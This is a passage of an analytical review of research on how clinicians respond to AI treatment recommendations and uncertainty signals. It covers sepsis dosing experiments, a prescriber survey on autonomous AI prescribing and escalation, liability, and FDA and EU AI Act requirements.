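These figures are reassuring about gross errors but less so about false alarms. If 5 in every 100 recommendations were unsafe, physicians who behaved this way would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe doses and 28 of the 95 safe ones. Physicians still took account of advice they rejected, because the weight they gave to the AI's dose in their revised prescription did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

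Of the 38 physicians, the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked fixated on the AI's screen 37% more often after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. They did not look more at the AI's explanations, one of which described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, or at the monitor, chart or mannequin. An uncertainty warning might therefore draw doctors' attention to the screen without prompting them to recheck the patient, unless it specifies what to check.

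A physician can recognise an extreme dose without any uncertainty signal, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of doses may have inflated the 83%. An epistemic signal would be most useful for a dose that looks reasonable but is based on very few records, and the simulation did not include such a case.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested subtler mistakes. Their software finds the 100 most similar four-hour periods in past patients' records, groups them by which of 12 treatments the patient received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Each treatment therefore has about eight cases on average. If a fifth of those patients died, the standard error of the death rate would be about 14 percentage points, so epistemic uncertainty must often be large.

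On past records, following the software looked better overall than what clinicians had done. The advantage disappeared for patients whose plausible treatments, according to the software, differed widely. The researchers chose six complex cases and had five experts rate every treatment option in advance. They then asked 228 critical-care physicians to decide on at least four cases each, one of them without AI. Each physician saw one form of advice:

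| Advice shown | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid. No form of advice led to significantly better or worse choices than no advice, although the single recommendation came close to a significant improvement (p = 0.077).

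Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation chose a neighbouring treatment in 39% of decisions, for instance by accepting the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. Physicians without AI chose one in 26%, though the difference was not significant on its own. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose neighbouring treatments less often than those without AI. This pattern looks like giving advice partial weight, in line with the weighting formula, and it occurred without any uncertainty signal.

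By contrast, wrong AI scores made clinicians' treatment decisions worse in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. A wrong dose recommendation may be easier to correct than a wrong diagnosis, because a doctor can move only part of the way towards the recommended dose.

The results also cast doubt on displays that respond to uncertainty by offering more options, like the green range of acceptable doses in Liu and colleagues' sepsis system. Physicians who saw several options did about as well as those with no AI, and one complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." But a range of neighbouring doses may be easier to use than two or three conflicting plans. Experts may also have given low ratings to treatments that would have worked, and their ratings are the only measure of quality here.

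### When outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might not need an uncertainty signal if they could learn from their own patients when an AI is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

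In one experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone. In the other, 70% recovered with or without it. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Drug works equally well for everyone | Drug has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Treated, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
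| Rated effectiveness, highly sensitive | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, less sensitive | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the physicians' own choices made the AI's labels look right. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of those patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who compared only these overall rates would conclude that the AI had sorted the patients correctly. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare the treated patients in each group, whose recovery rate was 70% under both labels.

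This does not explain why physicians in the experiment with the useless drug rated it as fairly effective. Recovery rates were the same for every group, and the physicians had all the evidence they needed. Attitudes to AI, measured only in the experiment with the working drug, made no significant difference.

The physicians knew nothing about the disease beyond the labels and outcomes, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI could have been sensible. Physicians might have paid more attention to the outcomes if they had read that the labels came from very few patients, but neither experiment included such a warning.

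Watching patients closely when outcomes vary, as advised, can help a doctor treat the patient at hand. Given these findings, though, hospitals should not count on it to reveal that the recommender is wrong. To find such errors, they need someone to compare outcomes systematically.

### Words, numbers and past cases

People's responses may also depend on how a system presents uncertainty. For *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2021), Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues interviewed five cardiac critical-care clinicians at a children's hospital about software that predicts cardiac arrest within ten minutes. The clinicians cared more about where the uncertainty came from than how large it was. Four of the five said they paid less attention to the software when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off.

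They also said they would always reassess a patient whose risk was rising, however uncertain the prediction. That fits the earlier monitoring calculation, which uses the risk of deterioration and not the variance. Five people are too few to represent clinicians, and what they say in an interview may differ from what they do on a busy ward.

Harrigan and colleagues showed five clinicians three sketches of a risk curve. All five at first preferred the sketch that displayed the value with its margin of error, but when they looked at it they mainly discussed the value. The sketch that showed uncertainty through changes in shape led them to discuss how the risk and the uncertainty were related, although two found it unintuitive. They distrusted the sketch with fading colours because it reminded them of a faulty monitor. The display that users like best may therefore not be the one that makes them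 think about uncertainty.

The obvious way for a language model to express uncertainty is in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 members of the public answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the internet. Most also saw answers from an AI that was wrong half the time. For some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

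| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI with no expression of uncertainty | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

The improvement with "I'm not sure" was significant, while the smaller one with "It's not clear" was not. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. The study used the phrases to compare personal with impersonal wording, not epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.

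The researchers attached the phrases to answers at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. People who saw "I'm not sure" on half the answers were about as accurate on the unmarked answers (74%) as on the marked ones (76%). The phrase seems to have made them more careful in general, which helped because the AI was so often wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same caution could easily lower accuracy.

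Accurate uncertainty estimates can help people make better decisions. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. People who saw the AI's uncertainty along with its prediction did better than those who saw only the prediction, and a follow-up experiment found similar results for several ways of displaying the uncertainty. However, the researchers used the correct answers to make sure the uncertainty estimates were good, which a hospital cannot do for a new patient.

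When an AI is wrong, fluent explanations may mislead people more than probabilities do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people working on a reasoning task overcame 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when shown its predicted probabilities and 16.2% when shown explanations from a language model. Overall accuracy did not clearly differ. Digital Health Insights reports that in a study of skin images, language-model explanations caused the largest drop in lay participants' accuracy when the AI's diagnosis was wrong.

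The most promising format for a treatment recommender may be its record on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of reporting an AI's performance in an experiment with 272 participants. Participants made better decisions when told how well the AI had done on past cases like the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so their impressions would have been a poor guide to which format worked.

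In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians reading chest X-rays were 70% accurate with a retrieval aid and 64% accurate with the AI's prediction alone. But when the AI was wrong, the format made little difference.

A treatment recommender cannot report how often its past recommendations were right, because nobody knows how those patients would have done on another dose. It could instead show the records behind a recommendation, such as "41 similar patients received this dose, and 20 survived." A doctor could judge how much evidence there is from the number of patients, and how much outcomes vary from the share who survived, so one sentence conveys both kinds of uncertainty without naming either. These figures would not reveal hidden confounding, and researchers would need to test whether doctors use them as intended.

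### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown clinicians both signals for a treatment decision and measured what they did. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) gave prescribers a scenario of each kind, but asked what they would prefer. Other studies give clinicians a single signal. In a trial described in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, US pharmacists checked mock prescriptions with an AI that either reported its certainty or did not. UCSF lists a trial of whether 95% intervals help clinicians diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

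The lay experiments are good evidence that labels and a short tutorial do not reliably produce the responses the reading rules call for. A developer who adds the two numbers to a screen should not assume that users will treat them differently. But the experiments are weak evidence of how much a doctor would rely on uncertain advice, because doctors know more about their patients than the participants knew about houses and have far more to lose from a mistake. Expertise can also change the effect of a display, as MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports for skin disease.

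Holstein and colleagues also measured reliance without checking whether it improved people's estimates. Neither they nor Asrzad and colleagues could test the advice to watch the patient more closely, because their tasks involved house prices and insurance bills, which can't be monitored the way a patient can.

A suitable experiment could be small. Physicians could choose a dose for each of 16 written cases, see a recommendation rated high or low on each kind of uncertainty, and then revise the dose and say when they would next check the patient. This would take about half an hour at the pace of Sivaraman's participants, who took a median of 106 seconds per case. If physicians' decisions varied as much as those of Holstein's participants, 40 physicians would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.1 in how strongly the two signals change the weight of advice. More would be needed if physicians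 differed widely in their responses to the signals.

Some of the physicians should see instructions instead of the two numerical ratings, such as "Few similar patients on record: consider a second opinion" or "Outcomes vary widely: plan what to do if this dose fails". If physicians act differently only when they see the instructions, hospitals could leave the ratings off the main screen.

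## The case for showing confidence signals, and the objections

Even if doctors react to the two signals in much the same way, recording them separately could help hospitals, developers and courts. They can look at many recommendations together and, unlike a doctor choosing a dose, have time to ask why the recommendations were uncertain.

### Who could use the signals

The epistemic signal is probably more useful to clinicians than the aleatoric one. An intensive-care doctor already knows that septic patients respond differently to the same dose, but can't tell that a sensible-looking recommendation is based on eight similar patients unless the software shows it.

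Hospitals could use the signals to decide which recommendations to review. If most of a month's epistemic warnings concern patients on dialysis, the hospital could ask a kidney specialist to check those recommendations, or switch the software off for that group. A single confidence score would mix these patients with others whose outcomes are uncertain only because similar patients respond differently to the same treatment.

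Developers would learn from confidence signals where they need more data. Suppose a model has 100 records for one type of patient and 3,600 for another, and half of each group recovered. Adding 300 records to the smaller group would halve the standard error of its recovery rate, from 5 percentage points to 2.5. Adding them to the larger group would lower its standard error only from 0.83 points to 0.80. Where aleatoric uncertainty is the higher of the two, collecting a new measurement is more useful than adding records.

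When something goes wrong, regulators and courts need to know what basis the software had for its recommendation. *The Clinician's Veto* distinguishes documentation transparency, which covers a model's average performance when it enters use, from inferential transparency, which is a traceable record for each decision. A court cannot tell from an average accuracy of 90% whether the software had any basis for the prescription that harmed a particular patient.

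All of these uses depend on numbers that pass the checks described earlier. If the epistemic number were faulty, the kidney specialist would go to the wrong patients.

### What patients hear

Patients may also want to respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. They can plan for a bad outcome if they learn that outcomes vary widely. If the estimate rests on little data, knowing this may lead them to want a second opinion or a place in a trial.

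Doctors seldom give patients enough information to do this. For *Disclosing the Uncertainty Associated with Prognostic Estimates in Breast Cancer*, Engelhardt, Pieterse and colleagues recorded consultations in which 27 oncologists discussed further treatment with 198 patients with early breast cancer. The oncologists disclosed uncertainty in 97 of 197 consultations. In those 97, they alluded to aleatoric uncertainty 84 times and to epistemic uncertainty 23 times, and they were somewhat ambiguous about how precise the probabilities were.

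In interviews afterwards, patients mainly talked about aleatoric uncertainty. Even when the interviewer asked specifically about epistemic uncertainty, a quarter of their remarks were about aleatoric uncertainty, and many patients contradicted themselves. About one in ten patients seemed not to realise that the probabilities were imperfect.

Given these findings, patients are unlikely to benefit from seeing two numbers with technical labels. An oncologist could instead say, "Of 40 women like you, the cancer came back in 6. With so few women, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 in 100." The patient learns from the first sentence that her own outcome is uncertain, and from the second that the estimate is uncertain too. Engelhardt and colleagues call for guidance on how to communicate uncertainty, but their study did not test any particular wording.

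### What 136 prescribers wanted

*The Clinician's Veto*, published in June 2026, provides the most direct evidence on what clinicians want. It reports a survey of 136 US prescribers about AI agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

The survey described an agent that passes a new prescription to the clinician because it has low confidence, and gave a different reason in each of two scenarios:

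- **Scenario A:** several drugs are "clinically defensible", and the evidence does not clearly point to any one of them.
- **Scenario B:** "the patient's profile is rarely represented in its training data".

The researchers intended A to represent aleatoric and B epistemic uncertainty, but did not use either term with the respondents. Of those who answered, 59.8% said the scenarios called for a fundamentally different approach to the review and 9.8% saw only minor differences. Another 22.7% would approach both the same way, and the rest were unsure. The respondents then chose what the screen should show:

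| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Competing drug options with confidence values | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Other answers | 13.7% | 16.2% |

The shift between the scenarios was large and statistically significant, so these clinicians evidently cared why the software's output was uncertain. But they did not agree that it should abstain when its training data included few similar patients. More than half chose something other than the clinical data alone, and some wrote in that they wanted both the data and the options.

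Scenario A is also a poor example of aleatoric uncertainty. It describes unsettled evidence (a near tie or a lack of trials), not how much patients' outcomes vary. A better scenario would read, "The agent has data on thousands of similar patients. This drug is clearly the best available, but it fails in half of them." Clinicians would then have much less use for a list of competing drugs and more use for a plan for what to do if the drug fails. The survey did not offer a monitoring plan as an answer, so it provides no evidence about the advice to watch patients more closely when outcomes vary.

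The survey measured preferences, which may not match what helps. Respondents wanted to see competing options for Scenario A, but in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw several options chose no better than those without AI.

### Escalation and who sets the threshold

Escalation means the software stops and passes the case to a clinician. Respondents to the survey were asked how far calibrated escalation affected their willingness to let AI agents prescribe, and 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI prescribing without it.

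This survey result is weaker support for escalation than it looks, because the question had no option for people who would refuse autonomous prescribing even with escalation. Those people would naturally have chosen the strongest answer, and there were probably many of them. More than 83% of respondents opposed letting AI issue new prescriptions or refill high-risk drugs without a clinician's sign-off. Only 23.5% supported the most popular use, which was refilling low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

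Respondents also rated the safety of two agents that escalate, compared with one that never does. On a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same", the calibrated agent averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Preferring calibration makes sense. If a calibrated agent acts alone only when its confidence is at least 95%, at most about 5% of those prescriptions should be wrong. An agent that states 95% but is right only 80% of the time would make four times as many errors at the same threshold. However, the definition respondents read explained escalation but not calibration, so some may have taken "uncalibrated" to mean broken.

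Of the survey respondents, 59.5% said a regulator, an independent clinical board or a multi-stakeholder body should set the threshold, though none of these options won a majority alone. Only 5.3% chose the AI company.

The distrust of companies is understandable, since a lower threshold makes a product look more autonomous and leaves the hospital to deal with the extra errors. But a regulator cannot easily choose one number for every hospital because, as with abstention, the right threshold depends on who uses the software. A workable division would have the regulator set the calibration test and the least cautious threshold allowed, and let each hospital choose its own threshold within that limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already expects some local choice. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks manufacturers to describe any alert thresholds users can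 change, who may change them and what training those people need.

### Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

Many clinicians fear that a warning will protect the company and expose the doctor. If the patient is harmed, the record will show that the doctor went ahead despite a low-confidence warning. Liability was the overriding concern in the survey's open comments, and one respondent wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

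The survey tested this with four cases in which an AI prescription caused a serious drug reaction. In two, the agent prescribed without stating its confidence or escalating. In the other two, it stated its confidence and escalated, and the clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why. Within each pair, the agent's confidence was low in one case and high in the other. Respondents rated how responsible each of five parties was, from 0 to 5.

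On average, respondents held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible than the clinician and the patient in all four cases. The evidence for this difference was weakest when the agent had escalated with low confidence (p = 0.017, against p < 0.001 for the other three). These averages understate clinicians' share of responsibility because they combine the clinician with the patient, whom respondents held least responsible in every case even though the patient had consented to the use of AI. According to a note on the paper's chart of the five parties, however, respondents did not hold organisations more responsible than individuals when the agent escalated.

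The agent's confidence made small differences:

- When it had not escalated, respondents held the AI company 0.29 points more responsible if the agent had been highly confident than if its confidence had been low.
- When it had escalated, they held the clinician 0.16 points less responsible if the agent had been highly confident.

*The Clinician's Veto* concludes from the second result that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can make a real judgement under acknowledged uncertainty. A difference of 0.16 points in an exploratory comparison, uncorrected for multiple tests, is weak support for that conclusion. The result fits the fear just as well, since colleagues blamed a clinician slightly more for agreeing with an agent that had displayed uncertainty. The ratings are also opinions about fairness, and a court applying malpractice law could decide differently.

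The paper proposes assigning responsibility for bad outcomes according to the kind of uncertainty involved. Responsibility would fall more naturally on the clinician who made the final decision when the uncertainty was aleatoric, and on the developer when it was epistemic, on the grounds that the developer's calibration failed to mark the limits of the system's competence. This has some appeal, but a developer whose system correctly warns of high epistemic uncertainty has marked those limits. Developers would also have a reason to label as much uncertainty as possible "aleatoric", and the choice of formula alone can change the epistemic figure fiftyfold.

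A better test would be whether the warning was informative and whether the clinician could act on it. Suppose 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. If the software flags 20 and they include 3 of the errors, 15% of the flagged recommendations are wrong, three times the overall rate. A cautious developer could flag 80, include all 5 errors, and claim to have warned about every one. But only about 6% of the flagged recommendations would be wrong, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from the warning. Courts could use such figures to recognise warnings that exist mainly to protect the developer.

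Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that doctors should accept responsibility for "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" (reported in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). They add that doctors really own this risk only if they still reason about the decision. By that standard, a warning shown to a doctor hurrying between two patients in shock transfers little responsibility. A hospital that wants doctors to answer for flagged cases has to give them time to review those cases and someone to consult.

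### Ignored warnings and false reassurance

Extra warnings take time, and people learn to ignore them. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, list alert fatigue among the main problems of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely known warning system built into hospital record software. They also note that physicians tend to reject AI that disrupts established ways of working.

The burden depends on when the software shows a warning. In a 20-bed unit with a new recommendation for each patient every four hours, doctors see 120 recommendations a day. If five patients are unlike any on record, all 30 of their recommendations could carry the same epistemic warning. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take two and a half hours. If the software warns once per patient and repeats the warning only when something changes, the review could take as little as 25 minutes. The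 software can also leave out warnings that could not change the decision, such as an epistemic warning when every plausible estimate favours the same dose. This is consistent with the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. Doctors may be less careful when the display shows high confidence, even though hidden confounding can make the software confident in a wrong recommendation. Leaving out the "high confidence" label would help a little, but doctors could still take the absence of a warning as approval.

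Whether the signal does more good than harm depends on how well it picks out errors. Take the earlier system that makes 100 recommendations, 13 of them wrong, and suppose that doctors catch half of the errors when there is no signal, leaving 6.5. The software now flags 40 recommendations. Doctors catch 80% of the errors among those and, in the worst case, none of the others:

| | Errors among the 40 flagged | Errors among the other 60 | Errors left |
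|---|---|---|---|
| Useful signal | 10 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Signal no better than chance | 5.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The useful signal reduces errors even though doctors stop checking the unflagged recommendations, but the useless one leaves a third more errors than showing no signal. A rule that required developers to display a signal but not to test it could therefore harm patients.

According to the FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in some groups of patients, may not be enough to control it. If a recommender is unreliable for dialysis patients, blocking its use for them may be safer than showing a warning for each one.

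### Validated outcomes and narrow scope

Some critics think that confidence signals for each case are the wrong safeguard, and that good evidence about outcomes and strict limits on what the software may do protect patients better. *The Clinician's Veto* sets out their argument in an appendix. Doctors routinely use treatments that nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Regulators of self-driving cars have focused on limiting where the cars operate and investigating incidents afterwards, without demanding an explanation of every decision. Real cases also often involve several sources of uncertainty at once, so software may not separate them reliably.

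The survey offers some support for strict limits, since respondents were most willing to let AI handle low-risk refills for uncomplicated patients. Patients might also agree about evidence. Hekler and Buettner cite a UK citizens' jury study in which 86% to 92% of participants, when they had to choose, preferred an accurate health care system to an explainable one, though a confidence signal is not an explanation.

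The paper replies that someone has to decide when an autonomous system should act alone, and that this requires a confidence signal for each case. This argument is convincing for software that prescribes by itself, but less so for a recommender that sends every suggestion to a doctor anyway.

A stronger reply is that trials and scope limits don't adequately cover every patient. A trial with 1,000 patients might include only 20 with a particular combination of illnesses, 10 on each treatment. If about half of them recover, the standard error of the difference between the treatments is 22 percentage points, so the trial provides almost no information about which treatment works better for those patients. The developer can exclude known groups, such as pregnant women, but can't list every rare combination in advance. A working epistemic signal would detect some of the patients missing from that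 list.

Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, combines the two approaches. The 2026 paper proposes that developers make three testable promises to hospitals:

1. The stated probabilities match what happens to patients.
2. The system works for the groups it is meant for, with separate results for each.
3. Its uncertainty rises when patients differ from those it learned from, so that it can defer to a clinician.

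If a promise fails, for instance because calibration becomes significantly worse than at the start, the hospital investigates and may suspend the system. Kelly admits that many of the measures have no accepted threshold. The third promise is essentially a test of epistemic uncertainty, but Kelly's suggested measures, such as the entropy of the prediction, do not separate it from aleatoric uncertainty. A patient whose outcome is very hard to predict would also score high, even if the system had seen many similar patients.

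The critics are right to put outcome evidence first. A confidence signal can add to that evidence but can't replace it, and too few systems have good outcome evidence. Hekler and Buettner report that developers had tested only 22 of 521 FDA-authorised AI devices in randomised trials. For a sepsis recommender, a trial is also the only dependable way to find out whether hidden confounding has made its advice harmful.

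### What the rules require

US federal law and the European Union's AI Act mostly require developers to describe how well a system works in general. Neither requires a treatment recommender to show a confidence signal with each recommendation, or to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

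1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous glucose reading.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

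The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions. Under the fourth criterion, the new version recommends that software show relevant "knowns/unknowns" for each patient, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

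This is the closest the guidance comes to an epistemic signal, but it might not cover a patient with complete and accurate data who resembles almost nobody on record. The recommendation is also not binding, and developers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

A sepsis recommender would probably not qualify for the exemption. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Its examples of software that can qualify include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Whether software that recommends fluids qualifies can therefore depend largely on how urgent the decision is.

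In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers software that counts as a device, the FDA asks for confidence intervals around all performance figures and a public summary that describes the statistical confidence of the system's predictions where applicable. It also suggests that the label mention known gaps, such as training data with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. A doctor could learn from such a label that the software is weak for some patients, but would still have to recognise that a particular patient is one of them. The draft is not in force, and an FDA agenda places the final version on the "B-list" of planned guidance.

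The EU's AI Act is stricter, and it is binding. Hekler and Buettner explain that it classes most medical AI as high-risk, including systems that recommend treatment. Article 13 requires instructions that cover a system's accuracy, limitations, known risks and performance for specific groups of patients. Hekler and Buettner suggest that developers use uncertainty estimates to communicate the limitations, but Article 13 does not prescribe this. Article 14 requires that people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. A confidence signal could help a developer meet the requirements of both articles, but so could other measures.

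The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

Voluntary standards are not much more demanding. *PRIME 2.0* (Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for research on AI in heart imaging, calls for researchers to document an estimate of uncertainty "if applicable".

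Two US initiatives move towards software that prescribes by itself. H.R. 238, a bill introduced in January 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber, subject to state and FDA authorisation. Utah is running a pilot with the company Doctronic in which an AI agent handles renewals of 192 drugs for chronic conditions. *The Clinician's Veto* argues that both initiatives have gone ahead before the technical conditions for safe use are met, and reports no requirement in either for calibrated confidence or for separate signals of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It adds that the FDA has not yet cleared any autonomous prescribing service.
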